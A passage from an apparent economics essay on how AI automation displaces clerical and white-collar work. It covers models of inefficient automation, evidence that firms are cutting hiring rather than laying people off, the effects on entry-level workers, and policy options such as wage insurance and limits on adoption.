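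Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Inefficient Automation* (2025). In their model, displaced workers take a long time to find new work and can't borrow enough against their future wages, so they cut their spending sharply in the meantime. Firms ignore this when they decide how fast to automate. They conclude that a government that can't support these workers enough should slow automation, for example with a tax, even if it doesn't want to redistribute income.

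The two arguments support different alternatives to a slowdown. Income support or loans would address the problem that Beraja and Zorzi describe, but they wouldn't create the training places needed to shorten Levy Yeyati's queue. Support can still keep people in the labour force, though. Levy Yeyati cites American evidence that longer unemployment benefits made people less likely to leave it and had little effect on how quickly they found jobs.

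### Less hiring, few layoffs

So far, AI seems to have affected hiring more than layoffs. Anthropic conducted interviews at 58 of its customers, and two thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Neely (2026) reports in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* that most of the reductions in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed. About a third came from not replacing people who resigned. Ten companies hired more, mainly to introduce the AI tools.

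Companies also cut outsourced work, which doesn't appear in their own staff numbers. Huxiu counts nine that did so in areas such as software development, customer service and legal work. Faisal notes that offshore contractors were particularly affected, so some of the lost jobs may be in other countries.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two American research and policy groups, found a similar pattern in national figures. Their paper, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. Irwin and Brown attribute the gap to a lack of hiring, but say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of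 it. The estimate also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, finds that unemployment has not risen among workers in the jobs most exposed to AI relative to those in less exposed jobs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*). The overall unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June 2026. Anthropic has an interest in reassuring the public, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

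An earlier Anthropic study, which explains the method and its limits, compared the quarter of American workers whose jobs were most exposed to AI with the 30 percent whose jobs had no measured exposure. The comparison could detect a difference in unemployment of about one percentage point or more. That quarter is roughly 40 million people, so several hundred thousand of them could have lost their jobs without the losses showing up clearly.

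These findings are consistent because a job can disappear without leaving a worker unemployed. Suppose an insurer doesn't replace a clerk who resigns to become a teacher. The insurer is hiring less, the country has one fewer clerical job than the trend predicts, and no clerk is unemployed. A graduate who would have taken the job might find other work or stay at university. If the graduate looks for a first job without success, the survey records no previous occupation, so the unemployment figure for exposed workers doesn't change.

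The effect should then be clearest among young people, and there is some evidence of that. Anthropic's study found that workers aged 22 to 25 were 14 percent less likely than in 2022 to start a job in an exposed occupation, though the result was barely statistically significant. It found no such fall among older workers. Irwin and Brown report that, in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for entry-level positions was 3 to 8 percent below its recent average. *AI Created Recession-Like Job Market for Some New Grads* (Palmer, 2026) reports that some graduates, especially in computer science, face a job market as tough as in a major recession.

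The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 percent in early 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, while the company tripled in size, according to a Chinese article in Wallstreetcn on the study by Wilmers and colleagues.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that American companies using AI had reduced junior hiring by 13 percent, but that effects in Denmark were smaller than 1 percent.

None of this shows what would happen if an industry switched within a year. The pace at which businesses have been adopting AI implies a 10–90 time of several years, and at that speed the claims example has no layoffs either. A country could therefore have low unemployment throughout a slow transition and still have large layoffs in the first industry that changed quickly.

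### How displacement changes later adoption

Lower wages make adopting the next agent less attractive. With Levy Yeyati's baseline settings, pay in the jobs that absorb displaced workers eventually falls by about a fifth. If clerks' pay fell that much, small claims firms would adopt nearly six months later, as calculated earlier. An industry that could suddenly hire experienced former clerks cheaply might also wait before automating its own office work.

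Staff departures can speed up or delay a firm's use of the agent. They let the firm reduce its workforce without layoffs, but clerks who hear about the plan may leave before the agent is ready. If 300 of the large claims firm's 1,000 clerks left early, the other 700 would fall behind by 75,000 routine cases a month. The firm might then rush the agent into use, or postpone the project and hire temporary staff. The clerks who can most easily find other jobs may also be the ones who know the unwritten rules and would make the best reviewers.

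A hiring freeze causes a similar shortage later. Neely warns that a company that hires no juniors for five years will lack mid-level experts in ten years. An insurer that still needed people to review difficult claims would have to recruit them from competitors, which might have stopped training clerks too.

Political pressure will probably depend on how visible the job losses are. Neely observes that employers can freeze hiring without an announcement or consultation, whereas 21,000 layoffs in one industry within about a year would be hard to miss. Some proposals would help workers without directly slowing adoption. Lichtenberg reports that Amodei has called for a universal basic income and for wage insurance, which covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. According to Irwin and Brown, the economist Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents,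 would instead use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in areas such as caregiving and education.

Workers may also demand limits on the technology itself, as the dockworkers did. A legislature can easily take more than a year to pass a law, so if the claims industry switched within six months, a limit would come too late for most of its clerks. The limit might still apply to the next industry, whose firms would then adopt agents more slowly because the claims firms had switched so quickly.
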